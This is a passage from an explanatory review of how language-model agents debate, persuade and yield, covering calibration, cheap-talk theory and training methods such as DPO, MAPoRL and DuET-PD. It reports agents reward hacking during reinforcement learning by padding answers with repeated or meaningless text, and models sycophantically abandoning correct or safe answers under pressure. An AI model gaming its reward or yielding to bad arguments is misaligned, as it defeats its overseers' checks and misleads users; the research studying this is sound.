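If both parties meet this condition over a long series of questions, and learn the correct answer after each one, their predictions come within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of questions in at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. Their final predictions are also more accurate than either party's first ones. Agreeing to within 0.1 on 90% of questions takes at most 1,000 rounds, though debates between language models usually stop after two to five. The condition may be more useful than the bound, because researchers can check it in transcripts of agents that state their confidence on questions with known answers.

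Two agents can agree and still not know the answer. In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two equally common connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the shop delivered. Whichever connector it saw, each agent puts the chance that the order and delivery match at 50%. They agree from the start and could repeat "50%" forever, although they would have the answer if they told each other what they saw.

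*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) shows that this can't happen when the agents' information is substitutable, meaning that one agent's information is less useful to someone who already has the other's. The connector types don't meet this condition, because they determine the answer together but are useless separately. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar condition for realistic learners. Whenever the pooled information would improve a prediction, at least one party's information must improve it a little by itself.

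### Shared goals and honest messages

So far the agents have reported honestly. Economists study when a speaker would choose to do so. They use the term "cheap talk" for messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener can't verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled an informed sender whose message influences a receiver's action, which affects them both. They looked for equilibria, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

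*Cheap Talk*, lecture notes by Wolitzky (2024), shows what happens when the sender's and receiver's goals differ slightly. Suppose a proposal's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to rate it accurately, and the sender wants a rating 0.1 too high. Exact reports can't be credible, because the sender would inflate them if the receiver believed them. The most informative credible message indicates only whether the quality is above or below 0.3. The receiver answers "below" with a rating of 0.15 and "above" with 0.65. If the quality is exactly 0.3, the sender wants a rating of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to misreport. As the sender's bias grows, the messages get vaguer, and at 0.25 or more they convey nothing.

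Full honesty is an equilibrium if the two sides want exactly the same thing, while talk helps neither if one side's gain is always the other's loss. Every such game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages carry no information, even when the goals are identical. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to make messages informative, and the receiver is right to ignore uninformative messages. A shared reward for correct answers therefore makes honesty and attention worthwhile, but it doesn't ensure that agents learn either.

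The problem changes when one agent can check what the other says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie about it. Showing a partner a calculation comes close to the second case, because the partner can redo each step.

Even a speaker that never lies can steer a rational listener by choosing what to reveal. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) builds on the theory of this, called Bayesian persuasion. Suppose agent B wants agent A to accept an answer, Y, whether or not it is correct. Y is correct in 20% of cases, and A accepts it only if it is at least 50% likely to be correct. B commits in advance to a test that passes every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones, then reports the result truthfully. Out of 100 cases, 20 correct answers and 20 wrong ones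 pass. A pass therefore makes Y exactly 50% likely to be correct, so A accepts it in 40 cases, twice as many as it should. A already understands the test perfectly and its beliefs are accurate on average, so to accept fewer wrong answers it would need to ask for a stricter test.

### Arguing, challenging and yielding

An agent should argue when it has evidence that its partner lacks, and it should send the evidence as well as its confidence. Chu and Shen tested this with two Qwen3.5 models and Gemma-4-E4B. One agent knew an order's requirements, and the other knew a product's specifications. Combining the two agents' probabilities gave the right verdict in 44 of 60 cases for each model, while passing the specifications to a final model gave the right verdict in all 60.

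When the agent with the evidence doesn't know which part matters, its partner should ask for it. In another of their tasks, one agent held a table of up to 64 entries and the other knew which entry they needed. When messages could total only 64 tokens, both Qwen models got 74 of 100 answers right if the first agent sent as many entries as would fit, and all 100 if the second agent first asked for the entry. Gemma left out the request in 32 of 50 exchanges.

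Challenging is worthwhile when the agent can check a specific step. In the earlier case where A should yield, Y had a 63% chance of being right. Suppose A can first test one step of B's solution, and that correct solutions always pass while wrong ones pass a quarter of the time. If the step fails, Y is wrong and A keeps X. If it passes, the odds for Y quadruple and its probability rises to 87%. Checking before deciding raises A's chance of being right from 63% to 91%. Asking "Are you sure?" is a much weaker challenge, since a wrong partner can answer yes as easily as a right one.

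An agent should yield when its partner's reasons survive the check, even if it was right to hold at first. When B is overconfident, X starts at 61%, so A should hold. If B's step then passes the check, Y rises to 72% and A should switch. When neither agent can check anything or offer a new fact, they have only their confidence and track records to go on.

### Where the standard fails for language models

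The arithmetic needs accurate probabilities, and a model's stated confidence is often too high. In one task from Chu and Shen, which gave the exact reliability of each sensor, both Qwen models calculated the right probabilities. Ordinary questions don't come with these figures. An agent can discount its partner's claims if it knows how often the partner was right on similar questions, but in a single conversation it usually has no such record. It must also discount its own claims. If A is right only 55% of the time when it says 70%, even the overconfident B in the table should win, because Y then has a 55% chance of being correct.

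*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, cites experiments identifying the calibration of stated confidence and the diversity of the agents as the factors that matter in debate. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) trains calibration directly, with a reward based on the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the true outcome. An agent that is right 60% of the time averages −0.67 if it says 60% and −0.78 if it says 80%, so it scores higher when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Agents may still ignore a partner's accurate confidence or react to it badly, so the method also trains them to use it.

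Independence is harder to restore. Models learn from overlapping text, and Chu and Shen cite work by Kim and colleagues (2025) showing that models' errors are correlated. In principle, an agent could subtract the part of two models' confidence that comes from the same text, as with the encyclopedia entry, but nobody can tell how large that part is. Agreement between different models therefore deserves less weight than the sum gives it, and agreement between copies of one model deserves even less.

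The rule from Easwaran and colleagues extends to questions with more than two possible answers. The agents multiply their probabilities for each answer, then rescale the products to add up to 100%. Suppose A gives X 50%, Z 40% and Y 10%, while B gives Y 50%, Z 40% and X 10%. The products are 0.05 for X, 0.05 for Y and 0.16 for Z, so Z is the best answer, at 62% after rescaling. If the agents exchange only their favourite answers, they will argue about X and Y and won't reach Z, whether they hold their ground or give way.

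## How does training on recorded conversations teach agents when to argue and when to yield?

Developers can record conversations between agents, find the replies that led to correct answers, and train a language model to favour similar ones. They can't expect a model to follow the rules of probability just because its instructions include them. Estornell, Ton and colleagues, who developed a training method of this general kind called ACC-Collab, object that most earlier work assumes collaboration emerges by itself when ready-made models talk, rather than treating it as a skill models have to learn.

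### Learning from a better and a worse reply

Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same conversation, with one reply marked as better. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to imitate good replies alone. Pairs also include the mistake, which is useful when the mistake is a habit such as giving in.

The most common form of preference training is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

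1. Take a conversation x that stops just before the agent's turn.
2. Record a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋.
3. Keep a frozen copy of the model, called the reference, as it was before training.
4. For each reply, divide the probability that the current model gives it by the probability that the reference gives it.
5. Adjust the current model so that this ratio grows for the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

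The training program does this by reducing a number called the loss:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y₊|x) / π_ref(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π_ref(y₋|x) ) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives reply y after conversation x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A smaller β lets the current model move further from the reference.

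An agent is asked for the original price of a shirt that costs $80 after a 20% discount. It correctly answers 100, but its partner writes, "20% of 80 is 16, so it was 96." The preferred reply is "20% off 96 is 76.80, so I'm keeping 100." The rejected reply is "You're right, 96." In this simplified example, the agent can give only these two replies, and before training it gives the rejected one 80% of the time.

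| | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Difference in log ratios | Loss with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 80% | 0 | 0.693 |
| Partway through | 60% | 40% | 1.79 | 0.608 |
| Late in training | 99% | 1% | 5.98 | 0.438 |

In the second row, the preferred reply has become three times as likely and the rejected reply half as likely, so the difference is log 3 − log 0.5 = 1.79. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) used β = 0.1 to train a model to handle persuasion. With β = 1, the loss in the second row would already be down to 0.154, and further training would change the model little.

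The formula compares replies only within one conversation. "You're right" is the worse reply here because of what came before it, but it would be the better one if the agent had started with 96 and its partner had shown that the price was 100. What the model learns in general depends on which conversations developers include. Without considering its partner's reasons, a model can fit the data perfectly by never yielding if the agent starts out right in every pair, or by always agreeing if the agent always starts out wrong. Only a mixture of the two rules out both habits, because the model must then use something in the conversation to tell the cases apart.

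### Growing a tree of conversations

Persuasion-balanced training, which Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal introduced in October 2024, produces such a mixture from a tree of dialogues. Two agents that disagree about a question start a conversation. At a given turn, the program generates several replies and continues the conversation separately from each. It scores the branches by the answers they lead to and passes the scores back to the earlier replies.

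In the shirt example, suppose agent A correctly answers 100 and agent B answers 96. A can defend its answer or give in, and the program continues the conversation four times from each reply. Each continuation scores +1 if A's final answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong. When A defends 100, it keeps that answer in three continuations and gives in later in the fourth, so defending scores (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. When A gives in at once, nobody reopens the question and all four continuations end at 96, so giving in scores −1. Because defending scores higher, it becomes the preferred reply in a training pair that teaches resistance.

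The same disagreement can also teach an agent to yield. After reading A's defence of 100, B can accept that answer or repeat 96. Accepting leads to the correct answer more often, so it becomes the preferred reply. A single conversation can therefore supply training pairs for both resisting and yielding.

Comparing branches of the same conversation is fairer than comparing separate successful and failed conversations, which might differ because some questions were easier. Two branches share the question and everything said before they split. Branching also gives credit to an early message whose effect appears only several turns later. The scores are still noisy when each reply has only a few continuations, because one lucky ending can change which reply is preferred.

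Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that training models only to resist persuasion made them poor at accepting corrections, while training them only to accept it made them poor at resisting misinformation. Training them to do both gave the best results on tests that included both corrections and misinformation. Dialogues between models with 7 or 8 billion parameters could also teach this balance to a model with 70 billion.

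A stronger and a weaker model then worked together to answer trivia and commonsense questions. Before training, the team could perform at either model's level, depending on which one answered first. Suppose one model is right 80% of the time alone and the other 60%, and the second speaker always adopts the first speaker's answer. The team then scores 80% when the stronger model goes first and 60% when the weaker one does. Balanced training made the order matter less, and the stronger model more consistently raised the weaker one to its level.

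### Finding the turn that convinced a partner

Meta's researchers used a related approach in *Collaborative Reasoner*, or Coral, a framework for evaluating and training agents. They released it in April 2025 and published a revised version at NeurIPS that year. Two agents hold a natural conversation over several turns and must agree on a solution. The revised version covers six tasks in coding, mathematics, science questions and social reasoning. Before training, the models failed in conversation even on problems they could solve alone.

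Such conversations are harder to score than debates in which every agent restates its answer each round. An agent may write "But did you include the discount?" without naming a price. To work out who persuaded whom, researchers need to know what answer each agent would give after every turn. They can try to extract it from the agent's message, but this fails if the agent hasn't committed to an answer. Or they can ask the agent separately, though the question might affect its answer.

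The blog post *Meta AI Unveils Coral* (2025) summarises three measures that depend on the agents' beliefs. Agreement correctness is whether the agents converge on the correct solution. Persuasiveness is an agent's ability to influence its partner's beliefs and actions, and assertiveness is its ability to keep its position when it believes it is correct. As the post describes them, only agreement correctness depends on which answer is right, so an agent could score highly on the other two while persuading its partner of wrong answers as often as right ones.

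The researchers therefore had to separate persuasion toward correct answers from persuasion in general when building the training data. They generated the conversations through self-play and built a second system called Matrix to produce them in large numbers. They then chose the turns that enabled one agent to convince the other of the correct solution, and used them as examples for supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The method needs no recorded human conversations, but it needs questions with known answers to determine which acts of persuasion to keep.

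The two versions of *Collaborative Reasoner* report different gains because they use different baselines. The April version reports improvements of up to 29.4% over an equivalent single agent using chain-of-thought, which means it writes out its reasoning before answering. The abstract doesn't make clear whether this is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. The conference version reports a gain of up to 16.7 percentage points over a single agent fine-tuned for chain-of-thought reasoning.

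Suppose a model scores 50% alone, 58% alone after fine-tuning, and 65% in conversation after collaborative training. The conversation score is 15 points above the original score (a 30% relative gain) but only 7 points above the fine-tuned score. The comparison with the fine-tuned model is more demanding because it excludes the benefit of any further training on such problems. Conversation also involves more writing than a single solution, so an equal-computation test like the one in *Who Convinced Whom?* would show how much of the remaining gain comes from the exchange itself.

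The gains held for models from the Llama-3.1, Ministral and Qwen-2.5 families. Human evaluators also found that the trained models disagreed more effectively and sounded more natural. This suggests that training didn't just make the agents stubborn, although an objection can sound natural and still be wrong.

### Testing resistance and openness together

Tan and colleagues measured yielding more directly with the DuET-PD test. They took 1,300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam set, and 946 from SALAD-Bench, where the agent must pick the one safe answer to a sensitive or harmful request. They used half of the questions for training and half for testing.

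Each model first answers a question alone. If it is right, it receives three messages in a row arguing for the wrong answer that GPT-4o-mini had picked as the most plausible. If it is wrong, it receives three messages arguing for the correct answer. Every message opens by asserting that a particular option is correct. Most then appeal to evidence, logic, experts, authorities or emotions, but one version only repeats the assertion. After each message, the researchers ask the original question again, but leave this check out of the conversation history so that the model doesn't see that it is being tested.

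The partner in this setup follows a script. GPT-4o-mini wrote nearly all the appeals in advance, so a good rebuttal from the agent can't change what the partner says next. The test measures when an agent yields, but not whether it can persuade others.

| Model | Exam questions: wrong answers corrected | Exam questions: right answers lost | Safety questions: wrong answers corrected | Safety questions: right answers lost |
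|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 51.1% | 26.3% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.4% | 71.3% | 63.7% | 24.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.2% | 85.8% | 61.1% | 26.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.6% | 89.7% | 65.8% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |

Tan and colleagues highlight that GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only 27.32% after the misleading messages. They describe this as the share of cases in which it kept its correct answer, but their formula divides by all questions, including those it initially got wrong. GPT-4o started at 55.85% accuracy and lost 51.08% of its correct answers, and 55.85% × (1 − 0.5108) = 27.32%. It therefore kept nearly half of its correct answers, which is still a poor result for the strongest of the nine models tested. All nine were from 2024 or earlier.

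The researchers call a model "gullible" when it gives up a right answer because of a misleading message, and "stubborn" when it refuses a valid correction. They find a trade-off between the two. Llama-3.1-8B accepted almost every correction on the exam questions, while GPT-4o refused about one in seven. They hypothesize that larger models rely more on their stored knowledge and become less adaptable.

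Llama probably wasn't adapting to anything, though. It accepted 98.7% of corrections and 96.7% of misleading arguments, a gap of two percentage points, so it gave way almost regardless of which side was right. GPT-4o's gap was 34 points, but that could be because models are usually less certain of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so any message would change the wrong ones more easily. An agent with accurate confidence should behave this way, but the gap wouldn't then show that GPT-4o could tell a good argument from a bad one.

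The results for the different appeals strengthen this doubt. Across both question sets, bare repetition made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abandon 32.2% of their right answers and correct 78.1% of their wrong ones. Adding evidence-based appeals raised both rates, by 8.7 and 7.7 percentage points, to 40.9% and 85.8%. The partner's assertion alone seems to have been enough to sway the seven open models, which lost 76.0% of their right answers to repetition. Elaborate arguments didn't increase this rate, and emotional appeals reduced it by about ten points.

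On safety questions, five of the seven open models were easier to argue out of a safe answer than into one. Newer versions also gave up more safe answers than their predecessors. Qwen2.5-7B gave up 75.1%, for example, compared with 44.1% for Qwen2-7B. Tan and colleagues see a possible trend toward sycophancy and suspect that training on human preferences causes it, but they did not test this. Qwen2.5 also accepted twice as many corrections as Qwen2, so it had become more likely to yield in general.

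### Training an agent to do both

Tan and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B with two sets of preference pairs. The "Resist" set covers only conversations with misleading messages, while the "Holistic" set adds conversations with corrective ones. Both sets include some pairs that reward the right answer before any persuasion begins.

GPT-4o-mini, which was given the correct answer in advance, wrote the preferred replies without a tree search. Each reply either politely refuted a misleading message or gave thanks for a correction and explained why it was right. Every turn produced two pairs. In the first, GPT-4o-mini's reply is preferred to Llama's original reply. In the second, the correct answer is preferred once GPT-4o-mini's reply is part of the conversation. Three turns gave six pairs for each question and type of appeal. The Resist set had 25,610 pairs and the Holistic set had 48,332.

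The "prevails" columns below, calculated from the published rates, show how often the correct answer would prevail if the agent faced misleading and corrective partners equally often. A coin toss would give 50%.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Exam: corrected | Exam: lost | Exam: correct answer prevails | Safety: corrected | Safety: lost | Safety: correct answer prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
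| Untrained | 98.7% | 96.7% | 51% | 71.7% | 94.2% | 39% |
| Told to be cautious | 98.6% | 94.8% | 52% | 87.3% | 81.1% | 53% |
| Resist, all pairs | 14.4% | 6.6% | 54% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 50% |
| Resist, 20% of pairs | 92.3% | 72.1% | 60% | 64.8% | 13.6% | 76% |
| Holistic, all pairs | 89.4% | 73.5% | 58% | 70.3% | 14.0% | 78% |
| Holistic, 20% of pairs | 96.5% | 84.3% | 56% | 86.4% | 24.6% | 81% |

Telling the model to weigh the evidence carefully and not be swayed by incorrect information barely helped on the exam questions. Training on all the Resist pairs made it resist by habit, as one would expect from one-sided data. The model stopped giving up right answers, but on safety questions it accepted only 1.2% of valid corrections. It had gone from yielding almost every time to almost never yielding, and the correct answer would still win only about half of disagreements.

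Holistic training worked well on safety questions. Llama's accuracy after misleading messages rose from 4.21% to 76.54%, and it still accepted 70.3% of corrections. The improvement was much smaller on the exam questions, where the trained model still gave up almost three-quarters of its right answers.

This difference probably arose because the model could learn to recognise safe answers, which often resemble each other. Many, for example, decline a harmful request and suggest legitimate help. After Holistic training, Llama's accuracy on safety questions before any persuasion rose from 72.0% to 89.0%, so it had become better at picking the answer on its own. Its starting accuracy on MMLU-Pro hardly changed, from 37.4% to 37.5%, and learning to refute wrong claims politely is of little use to an agent that can't tell which claims are wrong.

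This also complicates the safety comparison. The untrained model began with about 132 wrong answers on the 472 test questions, and the Holistic model with about 52. The similar correction rates of 71.7% and 70.3% therefore come from different sets of questions, and the Holistic model's 52 are presumably harder than average.

The balance between arguing and yielding depends on the amount of training as well as the mix of conversations. Training on a fifth of the Resist pairs gave slightly better results on both exam measures than training on the entire Holistic set, and almost as good results on safety, with about a ninth as many pairs. Some of the apparent balance therefore comes from limiting how much the model is trained against giving in. The corrective conversations mainly keep the model from becoming stubborn as training continues, so developers who include both kinds of conversation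 don't have to stop at exactly the right moment. With 40% of the Resist pairs, Llama accepted just 10.4% of safety corrections, compared with 80.1% with 40% of the Holistic pairs.

Tan and colleagues call their training methods initial baselines and acknowledge that many of the improvements are marginal. They also note that multiple-choice questions simplify real dialogue, and that no human judges checked how persuasive or natural the appeals were.

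### When the right answer comes from a bad argument

All three methods use the correct answer to decide which replies to reward, and none checks whether the reasons in a message support its conclusion. In the shirt example, agent A could persuade B of 100 by showing that 20% off 96 is 76.80, or by writing that every competent model gets this question right. Suppose the calculation convinces B in three continuations out of four and the taunt in all four. A program that scores replies only by final answers would score the taunt higher, and DPO would make it more likely. Coral has the same limitation because it selects turns that led a partner to the correct solution, and a turn can do that through pressure or a faulty calculation.

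The messages that Tan and colleagues used show a similar problem on the listener's side. One psychology question asks what kind of variables a functional analysis identifies. The right answer is "controlling", and the misleading messages argue for "dependent". The appeal to expertise for the right answer quotes "Dr. Jane Smith, a renowned behavioral psychologist", while the one for the wrong answer quotes "Dr. John Smith, a renowned psychologist". Both messages tell the listener to trust the experts, and GPT-4o-mini appears to have invented both experts. The two appeals to authority likewise attribute opposite conclusions to the American Psychological Association.

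In conversations like these, Holistic training rewards the model for thanking a partner who cites Jane Smith and for refuting one who cites John Smith. Neither citation gives the model a reason it can check. It can get both cases right only if it already leans toward the correct answer, "controlling", and in the first case it also learns to thank a partner for citing what is probably a made-up source.

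## How does training several agents together reward persuasion and correction?

In a recorded conversation, the partner can't react to anything the model learns. Co-training removes this limit because the partner learns too. MAPoRL, which Park and colleagues published in February 2025, co-trains agents with reinforcement learning. An agent's reward depends partly on the answers its partners give afterwards.

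### Why a fixed partner can teach the wrong habit

Park and colleagues use a simplified game to motivate co-training. Two agents take two turns on a hard question. On each turn, an agent can collaborate by offering a partial or exploratory idea, or work independently with a conventional method. Working independently earns R_ind, the chance of being right immediately, and collaborating earns a smaller reward, R_col. If both agents collaborate on the first turn, their ideas combine and each earns R_syn = 1 on the second. Otherwise, each does best to work independently on the second turn.

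Suppose R_ind is 0.6 and R_col is 0.5. An agent that works independently twice earns 1.2. One that starts by collaborating earns 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 if its partner does the same, and 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 if not. If the partner collaborates with probability π, collaborating is the better choice when

(R_syn − R_ind) × π ≥ R_ind − R_col,

which here means π must be at least 0.25. Against a fixed partner that collaborates 20% of the time, collaborating earns 1.18 on average, so training teaches the agent to work alone. This is the best response to that partner, but both agents would earn 1.5 if the partner could learn too.

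When both agents learn, they settle on collaboration if R_syn > 3R_ind − 2R_col. (The paper states this condition with R_ind and R_col swapped, but the version here follows from its proof.) In the example, 1 is greater than 0.8, so they collaborate. In simulations with 10 and 20 turns, agents tended to avoid collaborating even with fixed partners that collaborated 50% to 70% of the time. Pairs that adapted to each other collaborated much more.

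The game supports co-training only when the fixed partner is too uncooperative. In the example, a fixed partner that collaborated 30% of the time would teach an agent to collaborate. The game also leaves out persuasion, because the agents' ideas combine without either agent having to convince the other.

### Paying for a partner's later answers

MAPoRL's reward starts with a score from a verifier. Park and colleagues added a scoring layer to Phi-3-mini and trained it on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, with 20 of each for every GSM8K question. With a cutoff of 0.5, the verifier correctly classified 91% of solutions on GSM8K and 92% on ANLI, where a model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Training the verifier requires known answers, but afterwards it can score solutions to questions without them.

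Write V(t, i) for the verifier's score of agent i's answer at turn t, A for the number of agents and T for the last turn. The reward for agent i's answer at turn t is the expected value of

R(t, i) = [ V(t, i) + Σ γ^(t′−t) × (average of V(t′, j) over all A agents j) ] / Σ γ^(t′−t)

The sum in the numerator runs over the later turns, t′ = t+1 to T, and the one in the denominator also includes turn t. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later turns.

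With two agents, two turns and no discounting (γ = 1), an agent's first-turn reward is the average of its own first-turn score and both agents' average score on the second turn. If agent A scores 0.9 throughout and agent B ends at 0.9, A's reward is (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9. If B stays at 0.1, the second-turn average is 0.5 and A's reward is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7. A's reward is therefore 0.2 higher if it convinces B.

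| A's scores | B's scores | A's first-turn reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, then 0.9 | 0.1, then 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9, then 0.9 | 0.1, then 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.9, then 0.1 | 0.1, then 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1, then 0.1 | 0.9, then 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.1, then 0.1 | 0.9, then 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the last row, A persuades B of a wrong answer and receives 0.2 less reward than if it had failed. An agent therefore gains from persuading another only when the verifier scores the answer highly.

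It also rewards the listener more than the speaker. On the last turn, an agent's reward is its own score, so B gains 0.8 by moving from 0.1 to 0.9. A would lose the same amount by abandoning a right answer.

A earns its 0.2 no matter why B changed its answer, even if B would have found the mistake on its own. It takes repeated conversations to find out which messages tend to come before better answers.

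B may also change its answer because of the verifier's scores rather than A's reasoning. From the second turn on, the prompt shows each agent the score for every answer and describes these scores as generally quite reliable. An agent could raise its reward by copying the highest-scoring answer without weighing any argument.

### Bonuses for changing minds

Park and colleagues also tried adding bonuses and penalties for particular switches. The α terms apply to an agent's own revisions, and the β terms to its influence on the majority of the other agents.

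| Change from one turn to the next | What the bonus depends on | If that was right | If that was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes from wrong to right | The majority's earlier answer | +α₁ | +α₀ |
| Agent goes from right to wrong | The majority's earlier answer | −α₁ | −α₀ |
| Majority goes from wrong to right | The agent's earlier answer | +β₁ | +β₀ |
| Majority goes from right to wrong | The agent's earlier answer | −β₁ | −β₀ |

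An agent earns a bonus, β₁, when its answer is right and the majority then adopts it. It earns another, β₀, when its answer was wrong but the majority then answers correctly. β₀ is meant to reward mistakes that contain something useful, but an agent can also earn it when its wrong answer convinced nobody.

The bonuses had small effects. With α₁ set to 2, agents dropped a correct answer that the majority shared 2.7% of the time, down from 5.3%. They became slightly less likely to adopt a correct majority's answer (21.9%, compared with 22.9%), so the bonus mainly taught them to stay with a correct majority. Park and colleagues report a 2.57% improvement from α₀, but their published switch rates show no improvement.

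They also conclude that β₀ helped but β₁, the bonus for persuading others of a correct answer, did not. However, the column labels in those results contradict the definitions given with them. If we go by the definitions, β₁ is also associated with a slight improvement, so the experiment doesn't establish whether a persuasion bonus is useful.

### How the agents learn from a conversation

MAPoRL updates the agents with a multi-agent version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm:

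1. The agents discuss a batch of questions, and the verifier scores every answer.
2. For each agent and turn, a second network called the value function predicts the reward from the text so far. The advantage measures how much better or worse things went than predicted.
3. The program makes words with a positive advantage more likely and words with a negative advantage less likely.
4. It limits the size of each change. If r is a word's new probability divided by its old one and Â is the advantage, the program maximizes min(r × Â, clip(r) × Â), where clip keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a helpful word earns nothing extra once it is 1.2 times as likely as before.
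5. A small penalty discourages the agents from drifting far from the original model.

Each agent has its own set of trainable parameters for each turn, less than 0.2% the size of the base model. The updated agents then produce the next conversations.

During reinforcement learning, the agents also exploited flaws in the scoring. They first learned to give very short answers with little reasoning. After Park and colleagues penalized these, the agents sometimes repeated words, added text after the final answer or, on ANLI, filled the required length with meaningless text. Further penalties greatly reduced this behaviour. The same pressure to score well could favour unsound arguments that persuade a partner.

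### What co-training changed

The main experiment trained two copies of Phi-3-mini over three turns and tested teams of three. Training covered only the second and third turns, so trained and untrained teams started from the same first answers. The same-task rows below are sums of the published switch rates.

| Test and training | Correct on turn 1 | Correct on turn 2 | Correct on turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
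| GSM8K, untrained | 67.7% | 68.8% | 64.0% |
| GSM8K, trained on GSM8K | 67.7% | 79.7% | 80.9% |
| GSM8K, trained on ANLI | 67.7% | 71.2% | 72.0% |
| ANLI, untrained | 48.2% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| ANLI, trained on ANLI | 48.1% | 52.2% | 53.2% |
| ANLI, trained on GSM8K | 48.2% | 49.9% | 50.7% |

On GSM8K, the agents got better at both correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones. Between the first and second turns, wrong-to-right switches rose from 10.2% of responses to 14.3%, and right-to-wrong switches fell from 9.1% to 2.3%. On ANLI, wrong-to-right switches rose from 7.6% to 12.7%, but right-to-wrong switches also rose, from 7.2% to 8.6%. The agents had become more willing to change their answers on ANLI, but only somewhat better at choosing when to do so.

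The gains came from how the agents used each other's answers and scores, since training did not make the models better at solving problems on their own. Given only the question, the untrained model scored 60.9% on GSM8K, and the trained ones scored 60.4% and 61.1%.

About a third of the GSM8K gain and half of the ANLI gain remained when the agents had trained on the other task. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents learned a general skill in collaboration, but a habit of following the verifier's scores would also carry over between tasks.

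Imitation failed in the same setting. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the best 1,280 of 12,800 conversations between untrained agents, GSM8K accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points on both later turns. They acknowledge that much more data might have helped. None of these comparisons tests co-training against reinforcement learning with a fixed partner, so the central claim of the game remains untested for language models.

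### Training beside an unreliable partner

Agents trained together can become dependent on their training partners. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects this to free-riding, in which one agent leaves the effort to another. Suppose two agents each receive a reward of 1 if at least one of them works, and working reduces an agent's own reward by 0.4. An agent whose partner always works gets 1 by doing nothing and 0.6 by working, so it learns to do nothing. In a simple cooking game, standard training always ended with one agent avoiding movement while its teammate carried the onions. Two agents that have both learned to avoid work perform badly when paired with each other.

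A strategically risk-averse agent judges each action against an imagined partner that tries to do damage but pays a charge for behaving differently from the real one:

value = minimum over p of [ expected payoff against p + (1/τ) × KL(p, real partner) ]

Here p is the imagined partner's behaviour, KL measures how much p differs from the real partner's behaviour, and τ sets the degree of risk aversion. If the real partner works 95% of the time, doing nothing has an expected payoff of 0.95, but its risk-adjusted value is 0.92 when τ = 1 and 0.30 when τ = 10. Working is worth 0.6 whatever the partner does, so an agent with τ = 10 chooses to work.

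Qu and colleagues prove a general version for symmetric two-player games. For any δ > 0, once τ exceeds C/δ², the two players' efforts differ by at most δ in every equilibrium, where C is a constant that depends on the game. Risk aversion raised performance in the cooking game but slightly lowered performance with familiar partners in a game of tag.

To train language models this way, the researchers had each agent practise with an adversary that acts as a plausible but misleading partner. The adversary learns to lower the agent's reward while staying close to the real partner's behaviour.

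They compared this method with ordinary multi-agent PPO on GSM8K, using four Qwen models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters in three-round debates. When they paired agents of different sizes that had not trained together, joint accuracy rose in all six pairings, by 1.7 to 13.7 percentage points. The largest gain, from 71.1% to 84.8%, is the 19.27% relative improvement they highlight. When the trained agents debated with an untuned Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion parameters, their own accuracy rose by 1.6 to 8.4 points.

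High joint accuracy didn't always mean that an agent could resist its partner's wrong answers. The smallest Qwen model reached only 40.5% when paired with Llama, but when it was paired with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen, both agents were right on 87.3% of problems. The small model presumably adopted its partner's answers, which worked well with the larger Qwen but poorly with Llama. Qu and colleagues describe the debate experiment as a proof of concept.

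### Rewarding the listener

An agent can also practise judging conflicting arguments without a second agent. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one model writes eight solutions to a problem, then reads two of them and gives a final answer. The method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning, gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one at both stages. One version picks the two solutions at random. The other picks one solution for each of the model's two most common answers and presents them in random order so that the model can't learn to favour the first.

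The program then scores each reply against the others to the same prompt by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If six of eight replies are correct, a correct one scores +0.58 and a wrong one −1.73. If only two are correct, a correct one scores +1.73. The model therefore learns most from correct replies to prompts it usually gets wrong.

The theory behind this method extends the martingale result, under which plain discussion leaves an agent's average belief unchanged. Liu and colleagues add a "private critique", the extra weight that an agent assigns after examining the solutions themselves. Let p be the agent's current belief in the correct answer and m the total weight of its critique. The critique's advantage δ is the weight it is expected to place on the correct answer, minus m × p. The agent's average belief then rises in one round by

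δ / (S + m + wn),

where S is the agent's existing total weight, n the number of answers it sees and w the weight it gives each one.

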